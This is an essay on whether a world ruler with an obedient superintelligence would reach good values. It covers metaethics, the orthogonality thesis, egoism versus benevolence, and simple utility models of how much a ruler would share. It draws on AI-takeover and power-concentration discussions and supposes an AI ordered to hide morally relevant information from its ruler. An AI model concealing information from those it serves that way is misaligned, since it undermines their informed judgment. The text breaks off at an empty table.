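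A more suspicious ruler could order an obedient superintelligence never to show him anything that would make him want to give up what he has. This would solve the puzzle, because the AI would identify what to hide and he would not have to learn it himself. But he would have to think of giving the order early enough, and he might be uncomfortable admitting why he wanted it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes a more general motive of the same kind. An agent is more likely to achieve its goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become compassionate. He also observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. A ruler who isn't sure what he wants therefore has less reason to resist changes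 to his values than a zealot does.

The more strongly moral beliefs motivate the ruler, the more learning the moral truth could change him, but the more reason he has to avoid learning it. A weak moral motive, like the slight kindness that Herd relies on, might still give his subjects good lives without bringing about the best possible future.

### A true morality might look alien

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if realism is true, the correct morality would probably strike most people as very weird. The moral facts need not resemble anything people want now, and the ruler might reject them even after a full explanation. They compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would persuade the ruler after a million years of thought may not persuade him now, unless he already wants to defer to the views he would reach after that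 reflection.

If the moral truth is far enough from what people value, a ruler's subjects might be glad that he ignored it. Suppose the best future were one in which everyone alive had been replaced with minds in a uniform state of bliss. A ruler who learned this and acted on it would bring about the best future by the realist's standard, but it would be a catastrophe for the people who were replaced.

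Realists have reason to doubt that the truth is so strange. In Chappell's account, everyone has to start from what seems true, and we may reasonably be surer that pain is bad than of any theory that says otherwise. An argument for an alien morality would need familiar premises, and if its conclusion were repugnant enough, we could reject a premise instead. Unlike the priest, a ruler who doesn't age would also have time to learn whatever he needed to follow the argument, if he was willing.

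A ruler might not need an argument to find moral truths. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in the idea that we notice the goodness of an experience by having it. If that were so, very different minds could come to the same view, because they would all be noticing the same thing. A ruler could try new experiences and learn which were best. But the best ones might be possible only for a different kind of mind, much as a human can't know what it is like to be a bat. And a ruler who discovered that bliss was good might want more of it for himself without wanting it for others.

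### Can a brilliant mind want anything at all?

Bostrom rejects the hope some people have that great intelligence would be enough to make someone good, whichever philosophers are right about motivation. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one particular beach. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful for almost any end.

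The thesis is compatible with moral realism. It would hold even if some moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand them. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this man irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute that, saying only that the man could still be extremely intelligent.

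A realist can accept all this and reply that reflecting well involves responding to reasons as well as planning. On this view, a ruler who could see no reason to spare his subjects from agony would be missing something, however clever he was. This reply doesn't conflict with Bostrom's view because it relies on a richer idea of rationality than his. But an AI that made the ruler much better at getting what he wants wouldn't necessarily make him better at judging whether to want it.

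The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, mainly for artificial minds, and Bostrom says that human minds are very similar to one another compared with the full range of possible minds. A human ruler would probably start with some sympathy and a conscience, which the sand-counting AI lacks, so the thesis gives no reason to expect him to have bizarre goals. It applies more directly to his AI advisors. If understanding moral facts requires an ability that planning doesn't, an AI could be superintelligent without it, and might confidently give a wrong answer to a ruler who asked what was good.

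## If there are no moral truths, why would different people's reflection end in the same place?

If nothing is good independently of what people want, two rulers could reflect for as long as they liked and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. So an anti-realist who expects rulers to agree has to explain the agreement by something about the rulers or how they reflect.

### What a better-informed person would want

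On the simplest anti-realist view, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that "accurate" convergence would then mean everyone else adopting your present preferences. That won't happen, if only because most people care far more about whether they starve than about whether you do.

Idealizing subjectivism at least allows people to be wrong about what is good for them. Several earlier twentieth-century theories resemble it, and they differ in what they add to a person's actual desires. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right, roughly, if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine how everyone affected would feel. He is consistent, has no stake in the matter and no special attachment to anyone, and is otherwise a normal human being. Suppose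 a ruler wants to flood a valley where ten thousand people live to make a lake in front of his palace. The observer would imagine how each of them would feel about leaving home, and would probably disapprove. Learning more wouldn't be enough to turn the ruler into this observer, because he would also have to lose his personal interest in the lake.

Richard Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy", from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), leaves that interest in place. The ruler repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as he can, without anyone praising or blaming him. Brandt called the desires that survive this process rational. The ruler might stop wanting the lake after picturing the evictions enough times, but if he pictured them every morning for a year and still wanted it, his desire would count as rational.

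In 1986, Peter Railton imagined a fully informed advisor instead. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want, which is clear fluids. The informed Lonnie's wants for himself could be the wrong guide, since a man who knew everything would have no use for a doctor or a detective story. But the informed Lonnie's basic concerns still come from the actual one. To get from one person's good to what is morally right, Railton had to add a separate step, counting everyone's interests equally. Without it, a ruler who cared nothing for the villagers might learn from his informed self only how to fill the lake without flooding his own cellars.

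### The coherent Caligula

In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2007), the philosopher Allan Gibbard discusses G. E. Moore's point that two people could agree on all the scientific facts, understand all the concepts, make no logical errors and still disagree morally. Gibbard's most famous example is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer as much as possible. He makes no factual mistakes, and his desires are perfectly consistent. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* traces the example to Gibbard's 1999 article on Christine Korsgaard.

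Korsgaard thinks such a person is impossible. She argues that anyone who values anything must value his own humanity, as the source of his reasons, and that consistency then requires him to value everyone else's. But Caligula could accept the first step and refuse the second. He values his own humanity because it is his, and it is hard to see how he contradicts himself by not valuing other people's.

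Korsgaard and her critic Sharon Street are both constructivists. Constructivists think that any truths about what we ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*, 2011). In Street's version, you have a reason to do something if your judgment that you have one survives scrutiny in the light of your other judgments about reasons. Korsgaard expects everyone's scrutiny to support certain moral judgments, whatever judgments they start with, but Street doesn't. She accepts that a coherent Caligula could exist and would have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun (Guardo, *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*).

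In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Street argues that this is easier to accept once we imagine such people properly. The Caligula of the example has no desires at any level that conflict with making everyone suffer, and is barely imaginable as a human being. We tend to picture the emperor instead, who had sisters and favourites, feared assassins and liked applause, and a man like that almost certainly has such desires. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays also gets stranger when we fill in the details. Street considers a version of him whose preferences change at midnight. "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) describes this man's earlier selves as effectively at war with his Tuesday self, plotting to make the Tuesday self the one who suffers.

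*Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Barros 2019) defends Street's position and adds that hardly any real person is completely coherent. When we argue with someone about values, we usually look for an inconsistency and expect to find one. Barros suspects that we expect Caligula to be inconsistent too, and that some of our resistance to him, though probably not all, would fade once we accepted that he is consistent.

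Anyone who gives this reply accepts that there is nothing irrational about Caligula. If nobody like him ever rules the world, that will be because of how human beings happen to be made. But a ruler with a superintelligence may be able to edit his own mind and become someone evolution would almost never have produced. An ordinary cruel man is inconsistent, because he also loves his daughter and wants people to like him. Reflection could remove the inconsistency by weakening his cruelty, but it could equally well weaken his love.

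Caligula's subjects would then have little left to try. Barros discusses Bernard Williams's idea that blame can work on people who see no reason to behave better, because they still want the respect of whoever is blaming them, but Caligula doesn't want anyone's respect. When blame fails too, Barros thinks we may be justified in trying to stop the person, but nobody can stop a ruler with secure power.

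### Would even one person get one answer?

It is unclear whether even one ruler's reflection would give a single answer, let alone whether five rulers would agree. In 1994, David Sobel raised a problem for any theory that relies on a fully informed self. To compare the lives open to you, that self has to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing about the others. For example, a ruler might wonder whether he would have been happier as a village priest who had never doubted his faith. To know what that life is like, he would have to forget everything that makes him doubt, but to compare it with ruling, he would have to remember what he forgot. Sobel considered having someone live each life in turn, forget it, and finally recover all the memories at once. But someone who suddenly remembered a hundred incompatible lives might not be a good judge of any of them.

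Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that how we react to facts depends on what we are like. A timid man and a bold one who learn the same things about a sea voyage will react to them differently. If a ruler became able to see every possible life as the person living it would, little of the ruler's original character would remain. It is then unclear why the actual ruler should care what this changed person prefers.

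*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises a similar worry. On Street's theory, when a person's judgments conflict, the more deeply held one wins. If a man judges that he should eat a bowl of chili, but it contains nuts he is allergic to, his judgment that he should live a long and healthy life wins because it is tied to so many of his other judgments. But if he judges that he should have the soup rather than the salad, and also the salad rather than the soup, and holds both judgments equally weakly, the theory seems to leave him with no reason to eat either. A ruler could be as evenly torn between filling the galaxies with people and leaving them wild, and his choice might depend on something arbitrary, such as which book he read last.

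A ruler's reflection could still settle some questions. Every informed version of him might agree that plague is bad and that his friends should live. The versions would disagree mostly about choices that people have never had to make, and a ruler who controlled galaxies would face many of those.

### Two rulers who agree about almost everything

An anti-realist could still hope for convergence if there were one correct way to reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people's reasons for doubting that there are objective moral facts are also reasons to doubt that any procedure is objectively correct. If a ruler doesn't endorse the supposedly correct procedure, why should he follow it rather than the one he prefers? The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the resulting inquiry odd because it could veer off towards filling the world with bricks and, as long as it kept going that way, bricks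 would be the right answer.

If each ruler chooses a procedure, each has to make choices that neither facts nor logic can settle, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "free parameters". Suppose three rulers all believe that everyone's suffering matters equally and that they should put their own children first. One likes simple theories, so he gives up favouring his children. Another trusts his strongest intuitions, so he gives up on equality. The third doesn't much mind being inconsistent and changes nothing. Rulers could also differ in which arguments persuade them and how far they are willing to move from their present values. An intent-aligned AI would let them make all these choices for themselves.

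Their values have free parameters too. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, describe two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best. An example with made-up numbers shows how large that disagreement could be. Ines and Tomas both believe that only pleasure and pain matter and that everyone's count equally, and both want to fill a galaxy with as much happiness as possible. They have to decide which brains or machines produce happiness most efficiently and which experiences are best, including some that no human has ever had. Ines favours calm, unchanging bliss. Tomas favours the excitement of discovery, which takes a much more complicated mind, so the galaxy could hold either ten trillion minds in bliss or one trillion making discoveries. Ines thinks an hour of either is equally good, while Tomas thinks an hour of discovery is worth a hundred hours of bliss. Each therefore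 thinks the other's plan would achieve a tenth as much as their own.

Their AI could measure how long each experience lasts, what happens in the brain and how much each mind wants it to continue. Ines and Tomas would then disagree about how much these measurements matter. For example, a mind in perfect bliss may want nothing, not even more bliss. Tomas thinks this suggests that something is missing, but Ines thinks it suggests that the mind already has everything it needs. A realist can say that at least one of them is wrong, but if anti-realism is true, they may have nothing left to discover. They could split the galaxy in half, which would give each of them about 55% of the most they could have had, but a ruler who governs alone would have nobody to split it with.

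Hedonists have fewer questions to answer than other people, who also have to decide what makes a life go well, whether beauty or wild nature matters apart from anyone's enjoyment of it, and how to weigh these things against one another. They even have to decide whether a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first.

### Why people agree now

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so agreeing on them doesn't show that people are close to agreeing about everything. Ines and Tomas, for example, would both cure malaria. But once rulers had cured every disease and could have anything they wanted, they would have to decide what to do with all that health and wealth, and they might want very different things.

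People also conform to avoid the consequences of disagreeing, and over time they may come to believe what they first only went along with. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US federal government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Gibbard suggests that something similar shaped our emotions. If I resent you for taking a piece of cake that I wanted, I may reason that you had as much right to it as I did, or others may tell me so. People who couldn't control their resentment would have suffered for it in the long run, and Gibbard speculates that natural selection therefore favoured a tendency to control it. A ruler would have inherited this tendency but would no longer suffer for ignoring it.

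With fewer pressures to agree, rulers' values might drift, and a simple example shows how far MacAskill and Moorhouse's partly random walk could take them. Suppose two rulers start with identical values, and each takes one step in a random direction per century of reflection. After *n* centuries they are typically √(2*n*) steps apart, which is about 14 steps after a hundred centuries and about 141 after ten thousand. The typical distance keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

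Reflection isn't completely random, because learning certain facts, such as that a lake would poison the water supply, moves almost everyone in the same direction. But rulers with superintelligent advisors could learn most of the relevant facts fairly early and then go on reflecting for a very long time, with much less to stop their views from diverging.

### How far shared human nature helps

An anti-realist's best answer is that rulers are all human. *Humans in Funny Suits* points out that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. Street believes that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, and Barros adds that people who share a natural history and live in societies should share many values. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka guesses that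 most people would want a world of happy, recognisably human lives, and this guess depends on people being alike in these ways.

We can add this to the random walk by supposing that human nature pulls each ruler back towards a common centre. Say that in each century he loses a fraction *k* of his distance from the centre and then takes his random step. If *V* is the average squared distance from the centre, it stops growing when:

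*V* = (1 − *k*)²*V* + 1, which gives *V* = 1/(2*k* − *k*²).

With a pull of 1% a century, two rulers typically end up about ten steps apart, however long they reflect, and with a pull of 10%, about three. So even a weak pull, if it lasts, limits how far apart they end up, but a much stronger one doesn't bring them to the same point.

The pull may also be missing on some questions. Our ancestors had to raise children, find food and get along with their neighbours, so it makes sense that we might share values about those things. They never had to compare the bliss of one artificial mind with the curiosity of another. On questions where human nature doesn't influence our values, *k* is zero and the rulers keep drifting apart. Even if everyone feels anger and shows it with the same facial expression, people get angry about very different things.

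The pull might not last, either. Some rulers might stay as they are while others enhanced themselves or copied their minds into computers and then redesigned the copies. Habryka grants that humans might diverge radically as they reflect and change themselves. A ruler who valued his humanity enough might refuse such changes, but rulers could differ in how much they valued it.

This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that shared human nature could produce a future close to the best achievable. They compare that kind of convergence to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. They think it more likely either that there is almost no convergence, or that something about the world, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, would lead humans and aliens alike to the same values. Whether rough agreement would be enough depends on how easily people's reflective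 values could be satisfied. It would be enough if most people would be nearly as content with one galaxy full of free and healthy people as with any other future. It wouldn't be enough for Ines and Tomas, even though they agree about far more than most people do.

Shared human nature does much better by the lowest standard, that the future should be better than an empty universe. A ruler can meet that standard without finding the best experiences, as long as he fills some of the universe with lives worth living and the harm from his crueller wishes doesn't outweigh them.

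The middle standard, a good future for nearly everyone alive, is also achievable. Rulers from any culture want food, health, safety and the company of people they love, so they would know that their subjects want these things too, and a superintelligence could provide them at almost no cost. But nearly all humans put themselves and their families ahead of strangers, and rulers who do this could agree completely about what makes a life good while each wanted as much of it as possible for himself.

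## Could a ruler reason perfectly and still care only about himself?

Henry Sidgwick looked for a mistake in the reasoning of someone who cares only about himself and couldn't find one, so careful thought may not show selfish rulers that they are wrong.

### Two principles that both seem obvious

Sidgwick thought, in *The Methods of Ethics*, that two principles both had a claim to be rational. Rational egoism holds that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself. Rational benevolence holds that each person should give other people's happiness as much weight as his own. The two usually favour the same action, since a man who cheats his neighbours tends to suffer for it, but sometimes they conflict. Suppose a ruler has stored enough energy either to extend his own life by a thousand years or to extend the lives of a thousand other people by fifty years each. He should give the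 energy away according to rational benevolence, but keep it according to rational egoism.

Sidgwick thought an egoist would lose the argument only if he claimed that his happiness is simply good, so that the universe is better for containing it. He would then have trouble explaining why other people's happiness isn't good in the same way. But he can claim instead that his own happiness is just the rational thing for *him* to aim at. Common sense accepts that the difference between one person and another is "real and fundamental", and Sidgwick didn't see how to prove that this difference shouldn't decide what a person ultimately aims at.

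Sidgwick did not want to help the egoist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* describes his book *The Methods of Ethics* as in many ways the culmination of classical utilitarianism. Most earlier utilitarians had relied on sanctions, meaning the pleasures and pains that come to people who keep or break the rules. A ruler with secure power faces hardly any of these. God could still punish him, and Sidgwick accepted that a God who rewarded duty would reconcile self-interest and duty, but he did not find it self-evident that anyone rewards duty. A ruler who had stopped ageing might also expect any divine punishment to be a long way off.

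Sidgwick concluded that when self-interest and duty really conflict, practical reason is "divided against itself" and stops being a motive on either side, so the stronger of two sets of non-rational impulses decides. He didn't think people should therefore abandon morality, and he expected sympathy and upbringing to keep supporting it. But if Sidgwick was right, whether the ruler kept the energy or gave it away would depend on how much he happened to feel for a thousand strangers.

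### Attempts to break the tie

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), compared altruism with prudence. People look after their teeth today for the sake of who they'll be in thirty years, and Nagel thought this made sense because they see the present as one time among many that are equally real. Altruism, he argued, similarly comes from seeing oneself as one person among others who are equally real. If a man is standing on the ruler's foot, the ruler wants him to move, but also thinks the pain gives the man a reason to move. If so, it shouldn't matter whose foot it is, and the ruler has the same reason to keep off everyone else's.

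An egoist can reply that he sees everyone as equally real and applies the same principle to all of them, that each person has reason to relieve his own pain. To be consistent, he has to stop thinking that the man standing on his foot has any reason to get off. Most of us would find that hard to concede, because we often need other people to respond to our reasons. A ruler could concede it easily, since he can have the man removed. Nagel later accepted, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that some reasons depend on who you are, though he still thought that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it.

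Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that egoism is an unstable compromise. The egoist cares equally about every part of his own life and not at all about anyone else's. But if he can ask why he should make sacrifices for another person, he can also ask why he should make them for himself forty years from now. Parfit also denied that the difference between persons is as deep as Sidgwick supposed. On his view, a person's survival consists in the continuation of things like memories, plans and character, and these connections can weaken over time. This is more of a problem for a ruler who doesn't age than for anyone Parfit wrote about. In ten thousand years, the ruler may remember nothing of his present life and have none of his present tastes, and it isn't clear why he should save galaxies for that future self rather than give them to someone alive now.

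The ruler could become consistent by caring about everyone or by caring only about whatever he wants at the moment. Parfit called the second kind of view the present-aim theory, and it gives a ruler no reason to be kind unless he already wants to be. Parfit wrote that his own change of mind left him less worried about his death and more concerned about other people, but others may not react that way. *Death and the Self* (Nichols et al., 2018) found that Tibetan Buddhist monks, who strongly deny that a self continues through life, feared death more than any other group in the study and were the least willing to give up some of their own life so that someone else could live longer. Nichols and his colleagues had expected the monks to be unusually generous and unafraid of death.

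In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) offer another way to resolve the conflict, in favour of impartiality. They argue that natural selection explains why people put themselves and their families first, whether or not there is any good reason to. In their view, it doesn't explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, which people could have reached by reasoning. They conclude that we should stop trusting the intuition behind egoism, which would leave benevolence without a serious rival.

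Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, accepts this account of our origins for the sake of argument but argues that it discredits too much. The principle that everyone's good counts equally gives no guidance until we know what is good for people. The most likely starting point is that pain is bad for them, but evolution explains that belief better than almost any other, since animals that liked pain would have injured themselves and left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit egoism, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. The ruler would then have to count everyone's good equally without knowing what is good for anyone.

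Kahane also doubts that evolution favoured egoism in the strict sense. Favouring yourself and your relatives is a good way to leave descendants, but a person who cared about nobody else would probably have done badly in a small band where everyone knew each other. So evolution may explain why most of us *reject* egoism. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which has the same title as the earlier article, argues that egoism fares worse than utilitarianism once its evolutionary origins and its assumptions about personal identity are both examined. So a defender of impartiality may do better to combine Parfit's argument with the evolutionary one than to rely on either alone.

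But these arguments are aimed at people who believe selfishness is rational, and most selfish people have no such theory. They just want things for themselves. People who know that evolution gave them a taste for sugar still eat cake, and a ruler who learned where his selfishness came from might still be selfish.

### Why selfishness might not matter

Sidgwick's problem arises only when a ruler's interests conflict with other people's, and enormous wealth could make such conflicts rare. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a similar argument in their essay for Forethought. Spending on selfish wants has diminishing returns, because a tenth palace adds less to a man's life than the first did. The returns to helping others may diminish much more slowly, because the millionth person cured of malaria benefits as much as the first. So someone who becomes rich enough should spend nearly all further wealth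 on other people.

We can work this out for a ruler with *R* units of resources, who spends *s* on himself and *y* on others, and who wants to maximize:

ln(*s*) + *w*·*y*

The natural logarithm, ln(*s*), rises more and more slowly, so going from 1,000 units to 2,000 pleases him only as much as going from one to two. One more unit for himself adds about 1/*s* to his satisfaction, while one more for others adds the weight *w*, however many he has already given. He therefore spends on himself until 1/*s* = *w*, or *s* = 1/*w*, and gives away the rest.

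Let *w* be 0.001, so he cares very little about other people. He keeps 1,000 units and gives away everything beyond that. If he has 1,000,000 units, he keeps 0.1%. If he had only 900, he would give nothing and would seem completely selfish. A ruler who cared a thousand times less would keep the whole million, but he too would give away nearly everything if he had a trillion.

Herd reasons similarly in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, pointing out that most people give little to strangers but few give nothing, and asking how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. Herd uses the example of Russian nobles in the last decades of serfdom, most of whom Herd thinks weren't sadists and cared a little about their serfs' welfare. But treating serfs better would have cost money, and Herd notes that some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. The nobles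 resemble the ruler when he had only 900 units. Herd also suggests that people could be generous for a selfish reason, because most would rather be remembered forever as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy.

### Rulers who never have enough

The ruler's generosity depends on the assumption that his selfish wants run out and his kindness doesn't. Here are four rulers who each have 1,000,000 units and differ only in what they want:

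| Ruler | What he maximizes | Keeps for himself | Gives to others | Spends on a doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly kind | ln(*s*) + 0.001·*y* | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0 |
| Collector | ln(*s*) + 0.002·*s* + 0.001·*y* | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Token giver | ln(*s*) + 0.001·ln(*y*) | about 999,000 | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Zealot | ln(*s*) + 0.001·*y* + 0.002·*d* | 500 | 0 | 999,500 |

The collector cares about other people exactly as much as the mildly kind ruler does. But he also wants something he can never have enough of, and another unit of it is always worth twice as much to him as a unit given away, so he would give nothing even if he had a trillion units. If the 0.002 in his row were 0.0005, he would keep only 2,000 units and give away the other 998,000, so a small change in what he wants determines whether everyone else gets nothing or almost everything.

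MacAskill and Moorhouse see nothing incoherent in such wants. Someone might think two thousand years of bliss, or two thousand blissful copies of himself, would be twice as good as one thousand. He might want galaxies as collector's items, or more and more shrines to himself, even though he knows nobody benefits from them. If two rulers each wanted larger galactic art installations than the other had, no amount would satisfy both. *The value of moral diversity* calls powerful people of this sort "rivals" because they compete with altruists for the same resources: their wants don't diminish much as they get more, and they care what happens in distant galaxies.

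Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagree about how much of the universe a selfish ruler would want. One thinks that most people rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies, so a bad dictator might spoil only his own neighbourhood. Another replies that a self-interested ruler would send probes to gather all the matter they could reach and store its energy, so that he could survive as long as physics allows. I find this second ruler quite easy to imagine, because the only desire he needs is the common one to go on living.

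A third person in the same discussion argues that people never finish meeting their basic needs, because their idea of a basic need keeps growing. Two hundred years ago, hardly anyone would have called air conditioning a necessity. The commenter models people as having logarithmic utility from wealth, which means they always want more. Always wanting more doesn't by itself make them keep everything, since the mildly kind ruler has a logarithmic want too. It also matters whether their kindness is logarithmic.

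Helping the first few people satisfies most of the token giver's wish to help, and he gives away about 0.1% of what he has, however rich he becomes. The mildly kind ruler gives away 99.9%. Both start with the same weight of 0.001, so knowing how much a ruler cares about others isn't enough to predict what he will do. We also need to know whether a thousand times as many people in need would move him a thousand times as much.

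Today's billionaires offer some weak evidence about this. MacAskill and Moorhouse put their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return after inflation. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse also find very little correlation between how wealthy people are and what share they give, and they suspect the correlation may be negative within rich countries. If most people were like the mildly kind ruler, the share should rise steeply with wealth. A roughly constant share looks more like the token giver, with a weight of about 0.07 instead of 0.001.

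Billionaires aren't secure rulers, though. Many still run companies and need their shares to keep control, and some plan to leave most of their money to charity when they die. They may also be waiting for better ways to use their money. But a ruler with a superintelligence would have far more ways to spend money on himself than any billionaire has had, including ways to live longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people will probably spend a larger share of their resources on others in the future, but don't think this is a strong reason to expect people to spend most of their resources that way.

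The zealot is the least selfish of the four, since he keeps only 500 units. His subjects still get nothing, because he cares twice as much about his doctrine as about their welfare. He might want to fill the galaxy with temples, or to keep every other planet free of life. He would spend any extra resources on the doctrine too. In practice, he might care a good deal about preventing starvation and much less about providing luxuries. If his kindness were 0.1·ln(*y*), he would give his subjects 50 units, however rich he became.

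### Would 1% be enough for everyone else?

The token giver and this softer zealot give away only a tiny part of what they have, but some writers think that would be plenty. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1% could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. If their wealth doubled every six months, this would take eight years. A ruler who gave 0.1% would need three to four more doublings, or about two more years.

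*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that abundance could leave most people all right even under an extreme dictatorship. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that a tiny amount of redistribution and some private charity would let the poor live in luxury.

Sceptics doubt that rulers would give even that much. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of a $200 billion fortune is less than $100. Yudkowsky has argued, in discussing superintelligent AIs, that a billionaire won't give you that sum just because he wouldn't miss it. Billionaires do give away far more than $100, but they choose the causes. Several rulers might also need everything they have to compete with one another, as cousin_it objected to Herd.

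A selfish ruler might have his own reasons to look after people. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter argues that beyond physical needs, most of what people want involves other people, whether they want love or want everyone to cower. The reply is that an AI could be funnier, more attractive and braver than any human, so an uncaring ruler might prefer AI company and not need his subjects. If he did keep them around to cower, they might be worse off than if he had no interest in them.

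Even if the ruler does give 1%, he can take it back. If there were a 1% chance each century that he changed his mind, the chance that his subjects still had their share after ten thousand years would be about 37%. If his rule were secure, they would have no courts to protect that share the way courts protect a rich person's property today.

People also disagree about how good life on 1% would be. Over the next few centuries, it would mean health, safety and more wealth than people could use. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which is about AI rulers, looks much further ahead. A given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so people with a small share could never grow into minds as powerful as those in charge. The stars will also burn out eventually, and resources will run short. If staying alive takes a fixed amount of energy a year, the same number of people could live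 only a hundredth as long on 1% of the energy as on all of it.

Whether 1% could also produce a near-best future depends on how much value additional resources add. If the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of good lives, using 1% of the resources well achieves about 1% of what was possible. It would achieve much more if most of the value came from one flourishing civilization and further galaxies added little. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that satisfying moral views of this second kind takes few resources, and they recommend doing so for that reason.

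How the ruler uses the other 99% could matter more than the 1% he gives away. Building monuments would waste it without hurting anyone, but if he created servants, they could suffer, and there could be far more of them than people living well on the 1%. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a better possibility, in which a few thousand plutocrats take the galaxy, leave everyone else on Earth and need people to live on their planets. The plutocrats might fill the planets with their own descendants, whom they would probably treat well. After a few thousand years, these descendants would be nearly everyone alive.

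## Who decides how the rulers reflect?

A ruler who wonders whether he should keep most of the galaxies has to decide how to find out. He could question his AI, hold a public debate or think alone for a thousand years, and these methods might give different answers. Nobody can choose a method for him, so he chooses using his current values, even though he is reflecting because those values might be wrong.

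The circularity is easiest to see in a machine with one simple goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It judges both goals by which would lead to more paperclips, so it keeps making paperclips. A human ruler has many conflicting desires, so he is more likely to change his mind, but he too has to start from what he cares about.

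### Is any procedure the right one?

The ruler could escape the circle if one procedure for reflecting were correct regardless of what he thought of it. Joe Carlsmith, who was inclined to accept idealizing subjectivism, looked for such a procedure and didn't find one.

The best candidate is to give people all the information there is. This would correct their factual mistakes, but people also have to settle conflicts between things they want for their own sake, and Carlsmith doesn't see how more facts would help them do that. Someone who can't decide whether to put loyalty before fairness based on what they know now may not be able to decide with full information either. The order in which people learn things might also affect which values they settle on.

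Information can also change people in ways they would now call brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether to read it as part of her reflection. She would be glad afterwards that she had read it, but she can't infer from that whether it would enlighten or corrupt her. If moral realism is true, there is an answer, but she can't check it without already knowing whether egoism is correct.

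Perhaps people's own preferences about how to reflect should decide, but many people have no settled preferences about this, and those who do may choose badly. Someone might choose a procedure that fixes his beliefs on the first day and leaves him ignorant forever. To object that he wouldn't choose it if he thought about it more, we would have to say how this more reflective version of him had reflected. Carlsmith compares this appeal to telling people who disagree about voting systems to hold a vote using the best one.

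Requiring people to approve afterwards of the procedure they went through doesn't help much. If someone brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, you would probably think afterwards that your values had improved. Adding more checks doesn't help much either, because there is no obvious place to stop. Ten copies of you could spend a thousand years examining each step of your reasoning, but a hundred copies could then spend a million years examining the ten copies' reasoning.

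Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to choose for themselves which of their possible selves to listen to. One of Carlsmith's friends was upset that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self's values. But a cruel ruler who learned that his idealized self would be kind could reject that self's values too.

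Carlsmith thinks some procedures for reflecting are better than others. For example, hardly any plausible version of a person would want to spend everything on eating bricks, so people can be fairly confident that this would be a mistake for them. A ruler's choice of procedure matters most where plausible procedures disagree.

### One nationalist, three procedures

Suppose that Marek rules the world and believes that his own nation's interests come before everyone else's. He keeps the borders closed because he thinks this makes his people richer. He requires all of them to speak the national language, partly to keep them united and partly because he loves it. He also thinks that he is the right person to rule. He is considering three ways to reflect:

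- **Open debate.** Anyone may challenge any of his beliefs, and he will act on whatever he comes to believe.
- **Advice on means.** His AI may tell him how to serve the nation better, but may not question whether the nation should come first.
- **A future self with a veto.** His AI simulates him after ten thousand years of open debate and reports what he came to believe. The present Marek can refuse any of it.

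| Marek's commitment | Open debate | Advice on means | Future self with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
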